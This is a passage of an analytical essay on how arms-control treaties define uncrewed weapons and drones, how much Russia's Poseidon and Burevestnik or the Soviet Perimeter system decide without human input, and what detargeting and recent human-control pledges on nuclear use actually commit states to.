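- "Unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles" were not cruise missiles if they had design features that set them apart from cruise missiles on the outside.
- Neither side could convert such a vehicle into a cruise missile with a range above 600 kilometres, or convert such a missile into an unarmed vehicle.
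- Both sides stated that they had no plans to test or deploy unarmed vehicles of that range on aircraft, and promised to give notice well in advance if this changed. Target drones were exempt.

A missile converted into an unarmed vehicle could presumably have been turned back into a weapon, and it would have been hard to tell from one that had never been converted. That may explain the ban on such conversions, even though they would have reduced the number of weapons.

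These rules distinguished armed vehicles from unarmed ones. A Tomahawk carrying a camera was just as uncrewed as one carrying a warhead, and both could have steered themselves in the same way.

Vance also had a tactical reason for wanting the definition of a cruise missile to refer only to air-launched ones. A general definition might have strengthened the Soviet case for applying it automatically to any later limits on land- or sea-launched cruise missiles, which the two sides had restricted only in a temporary protocol.

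### Were armed drones banned cruise missiles?

The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies on aerodynamic lift for most of its route. Unlike the START definitions, this one did not require the vehicle to be a missile. Read literally, it also described armed drones, so a drone that took off from land and had a range the treaty covered was arguably banned.

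Russia made this argument for years. Its foreign ministry listed American production of armed drones among its complaints about the treaty, in a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014). Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov repeated the charge in December 2018, saying that American strike drones "fall into the category of ground-based cruise missile as stipulated by the treaty", according to Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework*.

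The State Department replied in a December 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), that "missile" meant a one-way system. The treaty therefore did not restrict Predators, Reapers and the other armed American drones, it argued, because they return to base and fly again. The department added that Russian companies had been developing armed drones for years.

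Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, offered a different defence in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He argued that Russia had provided no evidence that the US drones were weapon-delivery vehicles, the only kind the INF Treaty banned. This is hard to accept for the Predator and the Reaper, which the State Department itself described as armed.

Moore was more persuasive about timing. Russia made its charges public just after the United States had accused it of testing a banned cruise missile, and he thought it did so only because of that accusation. But the State Department acknowledged that Russian officials had first raised the issue of armed drones in the treaty's dispute commission more than 15 years before the department's fact sheet.

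The American position fits the ordinary meaning of "missile", but the INF definition did not mention a return journey. New START offers some indirect support. It defined an air-launched cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly from launch to impact using all its fuel, and based an airplane's range on a flight that ended in a landing. The two governments clearly expected airplanes to come back and cruise missiles not to. But New START was a later treaty with different definitions, so it could not settle what the INF Treaty meant.

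Russia accepted that combat drones differ in practice from cruise missiles. In October 2019, two months after the INF Treaty ended, Ryabkov said American officials had told their Russian counterparts to "stop playing the fool", since a cruise missile flies one way and a combat drone returns to base. According to TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, he said Russia understood this "perfectly well" but wanted it in writing. Russia had proposed a protocol exempting combat drones because they were recoverable. The United States refused, possibly because a protocol could imply that the original text covered drones, but Ryabkov gave no reason.

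Under the American test, a drone built to crash into its target would still be a missile, but an uncrewed bomber that returned to base would not. The bomber would also fail to qualify as an aircraft under the START definitions because it has no crew, so it would fall into neither category.

### Drones in export controls

The Missile Technology Control Regime avoids this gap by putting missiles and drones in the same class. It is a voluntary arrangement, founded in 1987, under which 35 countries restrict exports of missiles and uncrewed aircraft that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these.

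New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* explains that Category I includes ballistic missiles, space rockets, cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Vehicles can qualify whether or not they are armed or designed to return. A reconnaissance drone that SALT II would not have covered belongs in Category I if it can carry enough weight far enough. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so a crewed bomber is outside Category I whatever its range or payload.

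The New Paradigms Forum article calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones, which meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat its founders had in mind. The United States has since moved away from the original test in its own export decisions. In 2020 it began treating drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to a less restricted class. In September 2025 it said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft, instead of as missiles.

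These changes did not alter the regime's rules, which its members can amend only by consensus. The same drone can therefore be a missile under the regime's text and something close to an aircraft in American practice. Neither classification depends on what the drone does without human input.

### A missile that steers itself and a drone that does not

The Tomahawk and the Reaper show most clearly how "unmanned" differs from "autonomous." Huisken described the Tomahawk's guidance while the missile was still in development. Before launch, planners loaded its computer with height maps of up to 20 stretches of ground along the route. As the missile crossed each stretch, its radar altimeter measured the ground below, and the computer compared the readings with the map and corrected the course. Between them, it relied on inertial guidance, which tracked the missile's movements but slowly lost accuracy.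 Engineers expected the missile to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target, and tests had exceeded 2,000 miles.

Humans chose the target and planned the route, but the missile needed no instructions in flight. A Reaper's crew, by contrast, fly it from the ground by radio and decide when to fire.

| | Crew on board | Who or what steers after launch or take-off | Class under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
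| B-52 bomber | Yes | The crew, with an autopilot | Heavy bomber |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | No | Onboard guidance | ICBM |
| Air-launched nuclear cruise missile | No | Onboard guidance, on a planned route | Cruise missile, used to identify heavy bombers |
| Reaper drone | No | A crew on the ground | None |

The treaties used the word "unmanned" to separate missiles from aircraft, not to indicate who made the decisions. Negotiators needed the word for cruise missiles, which have wings and engines and can look much like small airplanes. A ballistic missile follows an arc that no airplane flies, so New START's definition of one did not need the word and does not contain it.

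Inspectors can see a cockpit, so a future treaty might use one as a rough sign of human control. Under the existing definitions, a change in control alone would not have changed an aircraft's classification. If the Air Force had replaced a Reaper's ground crew with software that chose its own targets, the drone would still have been "unmanned", and its status under New START would have stayed the same.

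## What do uncrewed nuclear weapons decide for themselves?

Once a crew launches a ballistic missile from a silo, it reaches its target without human help. Onboard guidance steers it while the rocket burns, and its warheads land about half an hour after launch. Nobody can call it back, although some experts have proposed adding a way to destroy missiles in flight. If delivery autonomy means what a nuclear weapon does without human input after release, the nuclear powers have relied on it since the first ICBMs.

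Having no crew therefore does not make Russia's Poseidon torpedo or its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, a new kind of weapon. They may differ from older weapons in how long they travel and what they have to deal with on the way.

A ballistic missile decides little for itself. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of how automation could affect the risk of nuclear war, says that ballistic missiles navigate by inertial guidance and that some types also take sightings of the stars. Planners choose the target before launch, and the flight is too short and predictable for much to depart from the plan.

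Software can determine where a missile goes. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that American missiles were aimed at the middle of the ocean instead, and that Russian missiles, if launched without a flight plan, would default to the American targets assigned to them for wartime. A Russian missile fired by accident would then fly to a target that planners had chosen years earlier, even though nobody had selected it that day.

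### From the order to the explosion

Seven steps in a nuclear mission require a human or a machine to act. Leaders authorise a strike, and a crew releases the weapon. The weapon has to navigate, get past any defences and head for the right target. Its warhead has to arm, which makes it able to explode. Somebody may want to recall the weapon or abort the attack before the warhead explodes.

In the table, "unknown" means that public evidence does not settle the matter.

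| | Silo-based ballistic missile | Crewed bomber with bombs | Burevestnik | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | National leaders | National leaders | Presumably national leaders | Presumably national leaders, perhaps after release |
| Release | Launch crew | Bomber crew | Presumably a launch crew | Submarine crew |
| Navigation | Onboard guidance | Crew, with an autopilot | Onboard guidance; any human input in flight unknown | Onboard guidance; any human input under way unknown |
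| Evasion | Decoys, if fitted, on a set plan | Crew | Planned manoeuvres; reactions to defences unknown | Speed and depth; reactions to defences unknown |
| Target choice | Planners, before launch | Planners, with changes possible in flight | Presumably planners | Presumably planners; no evidence of onboard choice |
| Arming | Crew unlocks, warhead completes | Crew unlocks, bomb completes | Unknown | Unknown |
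| Recall or abort | None | Possible until the bomb drops | Unknown | Unknown |

Automating the arming step makes an accident less likely. A ballistic missile's warhead typically finishes arming only after its sensors detect the forces of flight, which helps prevent an explosion in the silo. An autonomy rule that simply counted automatic functions would penalise this safety device.

Bombers give humans the most control. The crew can turn back on orders, avoid an unexpected radar, or hold off because something seems wrong. Like a missile after launch, a bomb cannot be recalled once it is dropped. A crew that fires cruise missiles gives up control much earlier, perhaps thousands of kilometres from the target.

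### Burevestnik's fifteen-hour flight

Russia says Burevestnik, a low-flying cruise missile, is powered by a small nuclear reactor and has almost unlimited range. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told President Vladimir Putin that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October. In the official transcript, quoted by Liang and Karamitsu (2025) in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, Gerasimov said the missile had "completed all prescribed vertical and horizontal maneuvers" and that this showed how well it could evade air and missile defences.

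The word "prescribed" suggests that planners had chosen the manoeuvres before take-off. A missile can fly a winding route around known radar sites without detecting any of them. The Express Tribune reports that Russia also calls the flight path unpredictable, but a route fixed in advance can still surprise the defender. The test figures give an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner, so a fighter pilot who found the missile could catch it. Designers would have good reason to let it react to a pursuer, but nothing in Gerasimov's account shows that they have.

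He also claimed "guaranteed accuracy" against well-protected targets at any distance, though Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia announces successful test of Burevestnik intercontinental nuclear missile* (2025) notes that he did not give the route. To be accurate after 15 hours of flight, the missile would have to correct the errors that build up in inertial guidance. Satellite navigation or terrain matching like the Tomahawk's could do that without requiring the missile to choose its target.

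Russia has not fully explained how it would use the missile. At the same meeting, Putin said that the armed forces still had to define what class of weapon Burevestnik was and how they might use it, and that "much work" remained before it could go on combat alert, according to Commersant's *Burevestnik missile are undetectable by conventional radar and can only be tracked*. Nine days later, he announced that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment, according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the first was accurate, Russia may not yet have decided when, if ever, a human could stop the missile in flight.

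The test record is also a reason for caution. Cole cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, which counted at least 13 tests since 2016 with only two partial successes. An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people. The October 2025 flight appears to have been the first successful long one. In August 2026 both of the Russian aircraft that track missiles and record their test data were at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests Burevestnik. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) took this as a sign of another launch to come. In a survey of the programme in late November, Cole mentions no later flight and writes that there is little independent evidence about whether either weapon is operational.

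### What is known about Poseidon

Putin said in 2018 that Poseidon was for attacking aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. The published figures for its size and performance come from Russian claims and press reports. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres.

Russia tested Poseidon on 28 October 2025, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Putin said the next day that a submarine had launched the vehicle with a booster engine and that, for the first time, its reactor had then driven it for a certain period. His account did not include how the vehicle steered.

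There is little evidence that Poseidon uses artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces. Horowitz and colleagues trace the idea that it might to a 2016 Russian press article. They also cite H. I. Sutton, an independent submarine analyst, who expects the torpedo to follow a fairly direct course and to use simple route planning, because simple software is reliable. Sutton's view seems more likely. If the torpedo really travels at 70 knots and a depth of 1,000 metres, it could outrun nearly everything sent after it, so complicated tactics would add little. But neither Sutton nor the article's writer had inside knowledge of the programme. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can select its own target.

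In their 2019 survey, they considered machine learning too easy to fool and too unpredictable for nuclear operations. Enormous improvements since then have made sophisticated onboard software more feasible, but they are not evidence that Russia has installed any.

As of late 2026, Poseidon is still in testing. Its first purpose-built submarine, the *Khabarovsk*, put to sea for trials on 17 August, according to Russian military blogs cited by Nilsen, though neither the shipyard nor Russian state media announced it. The submarine can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, cites Russian analysts interviewed by the newspaper Izvestia. They expect the navy to receive the submarine within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030. One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, also said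 that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. This is an outside analyst's opinion, but it fits earlier reports that Russia had developed a seabed launcher for Poseidon.

North Korea has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Haeil. North Korean state media reported in 2023 that one cruised off the country's east coast for more than 59 hours, in ovals and figures of eight, before setting off a test warhead. A vehicle could follow that pattern from a stored route, so even if the report is true, it is little evidence of how much the drone decides for itself.

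### Two days with a live warhead

Poseidon's long travel time matters more than anything known about its software. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda, it would take more than ten hours.

If Russia launched a Poseidon from the Denmark Strait and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire six hours later, the torpedo would still have 35 hours to travel. If Russia could recall it, the long journey would be an advantage over a ballistic missile, because leaders would have a day and a half to change their minds. Otherwise, negotiators would be trying to end the war while a nuclear strike was on its way.

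It is unknown whether Russia could recall the torpedo. Recall would be difficult because radio waves barely penetrate salt water, and other underwater links are generally slow and short in range. The torpedo could come up to listen at set times, but it would then be easier to find. A radio link would also give an enemy or a third party a possible way in. Horowitz and colleagues note that cutting the link would close off some of the routes for hackers, but the owner could then no longer recall the weapon.

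Nilsen calls Poseidon a second-strike weapon, meant for use after an initial exchange of warheads. A ceasefire might matter less by then, since the worst would already have happened. But the war would probably also have damaged the transmitters and headquarters needed to recall the weapon.

A longer journey also allows more time for something to go wrong. Software that follows fixed rules works well in the conditions its designers expected but often badly in others. Horowitz and colleagues cite several American F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. Their pilots could still fly them, but a torpedo with a similar fault halfway across the Atlantic would have nobody aboard and perhaps no way to report the problem.

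The risk from a fault depends on what the vehicle does next. It might stop and sink, leaving a reactor and a warhead on the seabed, or carry on toward the wrong stretch of coast, possibly in a country that was not at war. Designers can program a safe response, but that can fail too. Militaries can program a drone to fly home when it loses contact, yet in 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology.

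Loitering would reverse the order of authorisation and release. With a silo-based missile, leaders authorise the strike before the crew releases the weapon. A Poseidon waiting on the seabed would have left its submarine before anyone had decided to attack. Its release would not mean that a strike was coming, and the order to attack would have to reach it under water.

Uncrewed aircraft could patrol in the same way. B-2 pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 when Horowitz and colleagues wrote. A nuclear-armed drone that stayed in the air for days would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack, and a country could move it to warn a rival. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

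### Perimeter and the decision to launch

Everything so far concerns what happens after humans have released a weapon. Launch-decision automation is the use of machines to decide, or help decide, whether to launch at all. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that commentators often call the "dead hand". Accounts by former Soviet officers, which Horowitz and colleagues compared, describe it roughly as follows:

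1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would check Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detected one, the system would test whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the power to launch would pass to duty officers in a bunker.
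5. Those officers would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

Humans would still have taken the last step, but they would have been junior people with no superior left to consult. Some former officials said the Soviet Union studied such a system, and possibly built it, but never put it into service. Others confirmed that it was active without making clear how much of it was automatic.

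The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which seems odd for a deterrent, but according to the officers, its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths would feel less pressure to fire at the first ambiguous warning. An automatic system might thus have made a hasty launch less likely, provided its sensors worked and nobody switched it on too early.

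Leaving the final decision to a human is only a partial safeguard. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system had the final say over each shot and still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's output. Perimeter's officers would have had less information than Petrov, since the system gave them control only after losing contact with all their superiors.

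*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 article by two Americans, Lowther and McGiffin, who thought the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence to keep its deterrent credible. Critics answer that such a system could fail, and that there is almost no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

Perimeter and Poseidon automate different things. Perimeter would have changed who could order a launch, but the missiles in the silos would have flown just as they would on the Kremlin's order. Poseidon, a torpedo, could cross an ocean without further instructions after humans had ordered its launch in the ordinary way.

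A weapon that waits on patrol could combine the two. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that sent uncrewed nuclear platforms on patrol would in effect be delegating the decision to start a nuclear war to communications links and onboard automation. That fairly describes a vehicle that strikes when it loses contact with home, but it is too strong for one that stays inert until it receives a coded order, because that vehicle would not attack if it lost contact. Boltenkov's remark about a starting signal suggests the safer arrangement, in which Poseidon waits for an order, but he was describing what Poseidon could do, and Russia has published no rule requiring it.

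### Why a worried government might accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues explain differences between countries by how secure each one feels about its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident that it can retaliate gains little from more automation and risks accidents. A government that expects to lose its missiles or command posts in the first hour may see automation as the only way to guarantee that it can retaliate. It might automate its early warning, put uncrewed weapons on long patrols, let weapons choose some of their targets or make launching more automatic. Horowitz and colleagues expect this as a general tendency and do not claim that every worried government would do all of these things.

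Russia fits the first half of the argument well. Putin justified Poseidon and Burevestnik as responses to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and to the missile defences that followed. Russian leaders fear that the United States could destroy many of their missiles with precise non-nuclear weapons and then intercept the rest. The American position fits too, since the Air Force has had less reason for such fears and has preferred a crew on its nuclear bombers. China is less clear. Unlike American officials, who worry most about a false alarm, Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, and China has invested heavily in AI to help its forces recognise an attack faster. This AI would advise humans rather than launch weapons itself.

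The second half of the argument, that fear leads governments to accept risky autonomy, has weaker support. Horowitz and colleagues used a few cases as illustrations, not as a systematic test. Poseidon is also a limited remedy for that fear, because a torpedo can threaten ports and coastal cities but cannot reach inland missile silos or command centres. Horowitz and colleagues also note another possible motive for automating nuclear forces, which is that a regime afraid of a coup might want to trust fewer people with them.

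If the officers' accounts of Perimeter are right, a frightened government automated most of the steps to a launch but not the last one. Poseidon shows that Russia is willing to build a nuclear weapon that travels alone for days. Too little is known about whether it can be recalled, how it is armed and what it does when it loses contact to conclude that Russia has also handed over decisions that humans used to make.

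## What have states agreed about who decides to use nuclear weapons?

Governments have negotiated over control of nuclear use for more than fifty years, but outside the treaties that count launchers and warheads. The resulting texts are short, and none provides for inspections. Most deal only with the decision to launch. The clearest exceptions, from 1971 and 1994, deal with what a weapon does after launch.

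### The 1971 agreement on accidental war

During the first SALT talks, American and Soviet diplomats found that they both worried about nuclear war starting by accident. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the delegations set up one working group on what to tell each other after a nuclear incident and another on improving the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September 1971, almost eight months before they signed SALT I.

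The accident agreement was probably easier to reach because neither side had much reason to cheat. A government gains little by leaving its own weapons vulnerable to accident or mutiny. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with so little temptation to cheat needs hardly any monitoring.

Each government promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its precautions against "accidental or unauthorized use" of its nuclear weapons, which made it the judge of its own safeguards. The two governments also promised to notify each other at once of three kinds of event if they could create a risk of war: unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems. Each had to announce in advance any launch of a missile that would fly beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

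The agreement provided for consultations but not verification. Each side's radars and satellites might detect a missile launch the other had failed to announce, but they could not show how well the other guarded its weapons.

One clause of the agreement applies after a weapon has been released. If a weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident that might end in a detonation, its owner must immediately "make every effort" to make it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. On a plain reading, this would cover a Poseidon that left its submarine without orders. But the owner only has to try, and the agreement does not require it to build a means of stopping the weapon. The duty to announce launches would probably not cover a Poseidon test, because it refers only to missiles.

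The word "unauthorized" leaves another gap, since each government decides who or what may authorise a launch. If Soviet leaders had given that power to Perimeter's computers instead of its duty officers, a launch by the computers would arguably have been authorised.

The agreement has no end date, so the expiry of New START did not affect it.

### Frankel's proposal to destroy missiles in flight

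Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, proposed fitting missiles with a means of destroying them in flight as an additional safeguard. After an accidental or unauthorised launch, the government would send a command to destroy its own missile before it reached the target. With an intercontinental missile, it would have about half an hour to learn of the launch, establish that nobody had ordered it and send the command.

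Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that controllers could set off by radio if a missile went off course, according to the writer Eric Schlosser, who is quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website. The U.S. Strategic Air Command refused to put the same device on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to set off all the devices in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon, or make it useless.

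Frankel answered that designers could secure the system against an enemy trying to stop an authorised attack. This has some support, because governments already trust codes to prevent an enemy from ordering a launch. But a launch order goes to a crew, who can question it, while a missile in flight would have to accept or reject a destruct command by itself. A stolen command that worked on every missile could also disarm a country in the middle of a war. A separate code for each missile would reduce that danger, but not the suspicion that somebody had found a way around the codes.

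The Strategic Air Command's objection explains why the United States did not have such a system when Frankel wrote, but it is weaker evidence about later decisions or Soviet ones. Frankel connected the proposal to the 1971 agreement, which already obliged both governments to try to destroy a weapon launched by accident. Neither government needed a new treaty to build the system, and a rival would have benefited from it even without being able to inspect it.

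Poseidon's owner might have more than a day to decide, but would face a different difficulty in getting the command through deep water.

### How detargeting worked

In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May the long-range missiles under their command would no longer be aimed at targets. This step, known as detargeting, meant changing a setting in the missiles' computers. In their statement, printed in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), they said that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The pledge was an announcement of orders each president would give, not a treaty.

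According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States left no targeting information in three of its four missile types, the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper. The fourth, the Minuteman III, could not be left without a target because its older computer needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force set it to targets in the open ocean. Shortly before the announcement, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the United States, Russia and Ukraine, which still had Soviet missiles on its territory, had chosen several ocean sites as substitute targets.

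Russian officials later described their method as erasing a missile's targeting programs and replacing them with "zero flight missions", according to the Jamestown Foundation.

The missiles, their warheads and the crews' ability to fire them could all stay the same. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that either country could restore the targets in seconds to minutes. A government planning an attack would therefore have lost almost no time, and its rival would have had no warning of the change.

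### Why nobody could check it

The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* pointed out in 1994 that outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the governments would have to tell each other how they were carrying out the change, but those descriptions would not prove that either government had followed the procedure.

Satellites could not show where a missile was aimed, because a missile aimed at the Atlantic looks the same in its silo as one aimed at Washington. Inspectors would have had to read the guidance computer, which might have revealed how the missile's guidance worked. Even if a host country had allowed this, the inspectors would have learned only the target set at that moment, and an officer could have restored the wartime target within minutes.

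This makes detargeting the closest precedent for a limit on a weapon's software. Unlike the counting rules for MIRVs, which relied on flight tests to show what a type of missile could do, detargeting limited what a missile was set to do day to day. Both governments knew that the missile could do otherwise.

### What detargeting achieved

The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997) summarises the dispute. Critics said that the pledge was unverifiable and had no practical military value because the missiles could be retargeted so quickly. Defenders valued it as a sign of better relations and argued that a missile launched by accident would at least miss its strategic target. The Moscow Times' commentary similarly argued that if Russia lost control of a nuclear weapon, which American officials said was more likely because of the country's crisis, it would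 be better if the weapon was not aimed at the United States.

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disputed that the claim about accidents held for Russian missiles, the Arms Control Association reported. Reports cited by Horowitz and colleagues support his view, describing Russian missiles as reverting to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan. If the reports are right, detargeting protected Russians from an accidental American launch better than it protected Americans from an accidental Russian launch.

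It also offered little protection against a deliberate but unauthorised launch. Officers able to fire a missile without permission might also have been able to load its target first. The safety benefit was real but depended on the kind of accident and on how the missile behaved without instructions.

The political effects of detargeting are harder to judge. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* argued in 1994 that it had far-reaching implications for strategic planning, though some observers dismissed it as purely symbolic. In 1997, White House press secretary Mike McCurry still defended it as "a confidence-building measure", in remarks quoted in Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles*.

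The confidence rested on each government's word, which became a problem when American officials presented the pledge as a fact about Russian missiles. *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (Waller, 1997), presented to a House subcommittee, disputed the Clinton administration's claims that no nuclear missiles were targeted against the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* also lists a provision of a defence authorisation measure on presidential certifications that Russia had detargeted its intercontinental missiles, which was harder to certify than Russia's promise to do so.

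Such pledges were easy to make, and other governments soon made them. Britain and Russia agreed to detarget their missiles in February 1994, and the United States and China announced a similar agreement in June 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

In May 1997, Yeltsin appeared to promise that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. Aides explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a much larger concession, and inspectors could have checked it.

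### Pledges to keep humans in control

Detargeting changed where a missile would go but not who could launch it. Recent pledges instead address who can authorise a launch, and concern about artificial intelligence has prompted most of them. In 2021 the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government, recommended that major powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

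The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists later statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) adds the text of a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

| Source of the commitment | Main wording | Does it cover the weapon after release? |
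|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Possibly |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Probably not |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| U.S. defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Probably not |
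| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Possibly |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably not |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

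The United States, Britain and France submitted their text as a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its wording covers the warnings and analysis that leaders receive before a decision ("informing") and what happens after they give the order ("executing"), as well as the decision itself.

The three governments presumably used "executing" a decision to mean the human steps between a leader's order and the launch, such as checking the order and firing the missile. If they had also meant the flight to the target, they would have been breaking their promise when they made it, because no human controls a Trident missile after launch and all three countries keep ballistic missiles on submarines. The narrower reading would also allow a torpedo that crosses an ocean alone, provided that humans had ordered and carried out its release.

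The usual definition of a human "in the loop", a 2012 Pentagon one quoted by the Arms Control Association, requires an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. An ICBM meets the "in the loop" standard because planners and leaders choose its targets and authorise the attack before launch. Poseidon would also meet it if humans chose its target, even if nobody could contact the torpedo for the next two days. A weapon that picked its own target after release would not meet the standard.

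The British promise and the Chinese white paper could cover more than decisions, since both also refer to weapons. But control "at all times", taken literally, would rule out Britain's own missiles once they are in flight. The word "political" suggests that the British government meant that elected leaders would control whether the weapons are used. China's statement has a similar problem, and the word "relevant" lets China decide which systems it covers.

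### American policy and law

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing such decisions. The new wording may mean the same thing, but because it omits the reference to all critical actions, an official could argue that it requires a human somewhere in the process and not at every critical step.

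The word "informing" matters most today. Kimball's speech quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. They help it interpret large amounts of data. Kimball worries that leaders under pressure will trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, or choose from a list of responses that an algorithm has prepared. The narrower pledges would not protect against this, because a human would still make the final decision.

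In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions when the armed forces carry out the president's decisions. The policy assumes that the president has made a decision, and protects the steps that follow. Because it refers specifically to AI, it might not cover a launch system that followed fixed rules, as Perimeter seems to have done.

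### Agreement among rivals

After Biden and Xi met in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Theirs was the first statement in this group on which rival nuclear powers agreed, and it was among the narrowest. Neither government said what human control required, what would count as evidence of it, or whether it extended to the information on which a decision is based.

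The United States had earlier weakened the language to win wider support. The first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI included the promise about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the current version leaves it out, according to Kimball. A 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI used the wording again in its *Blueprint for Action*, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed.

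Russia has preferred to state its position separately. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI but opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, because international law did not clearly define them. The objection is reasonable, but Russia's own promise that human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field is no clearer. It might require human judgement from the Poseidon torpedo's release to its explosion, or only in the order to launch it.

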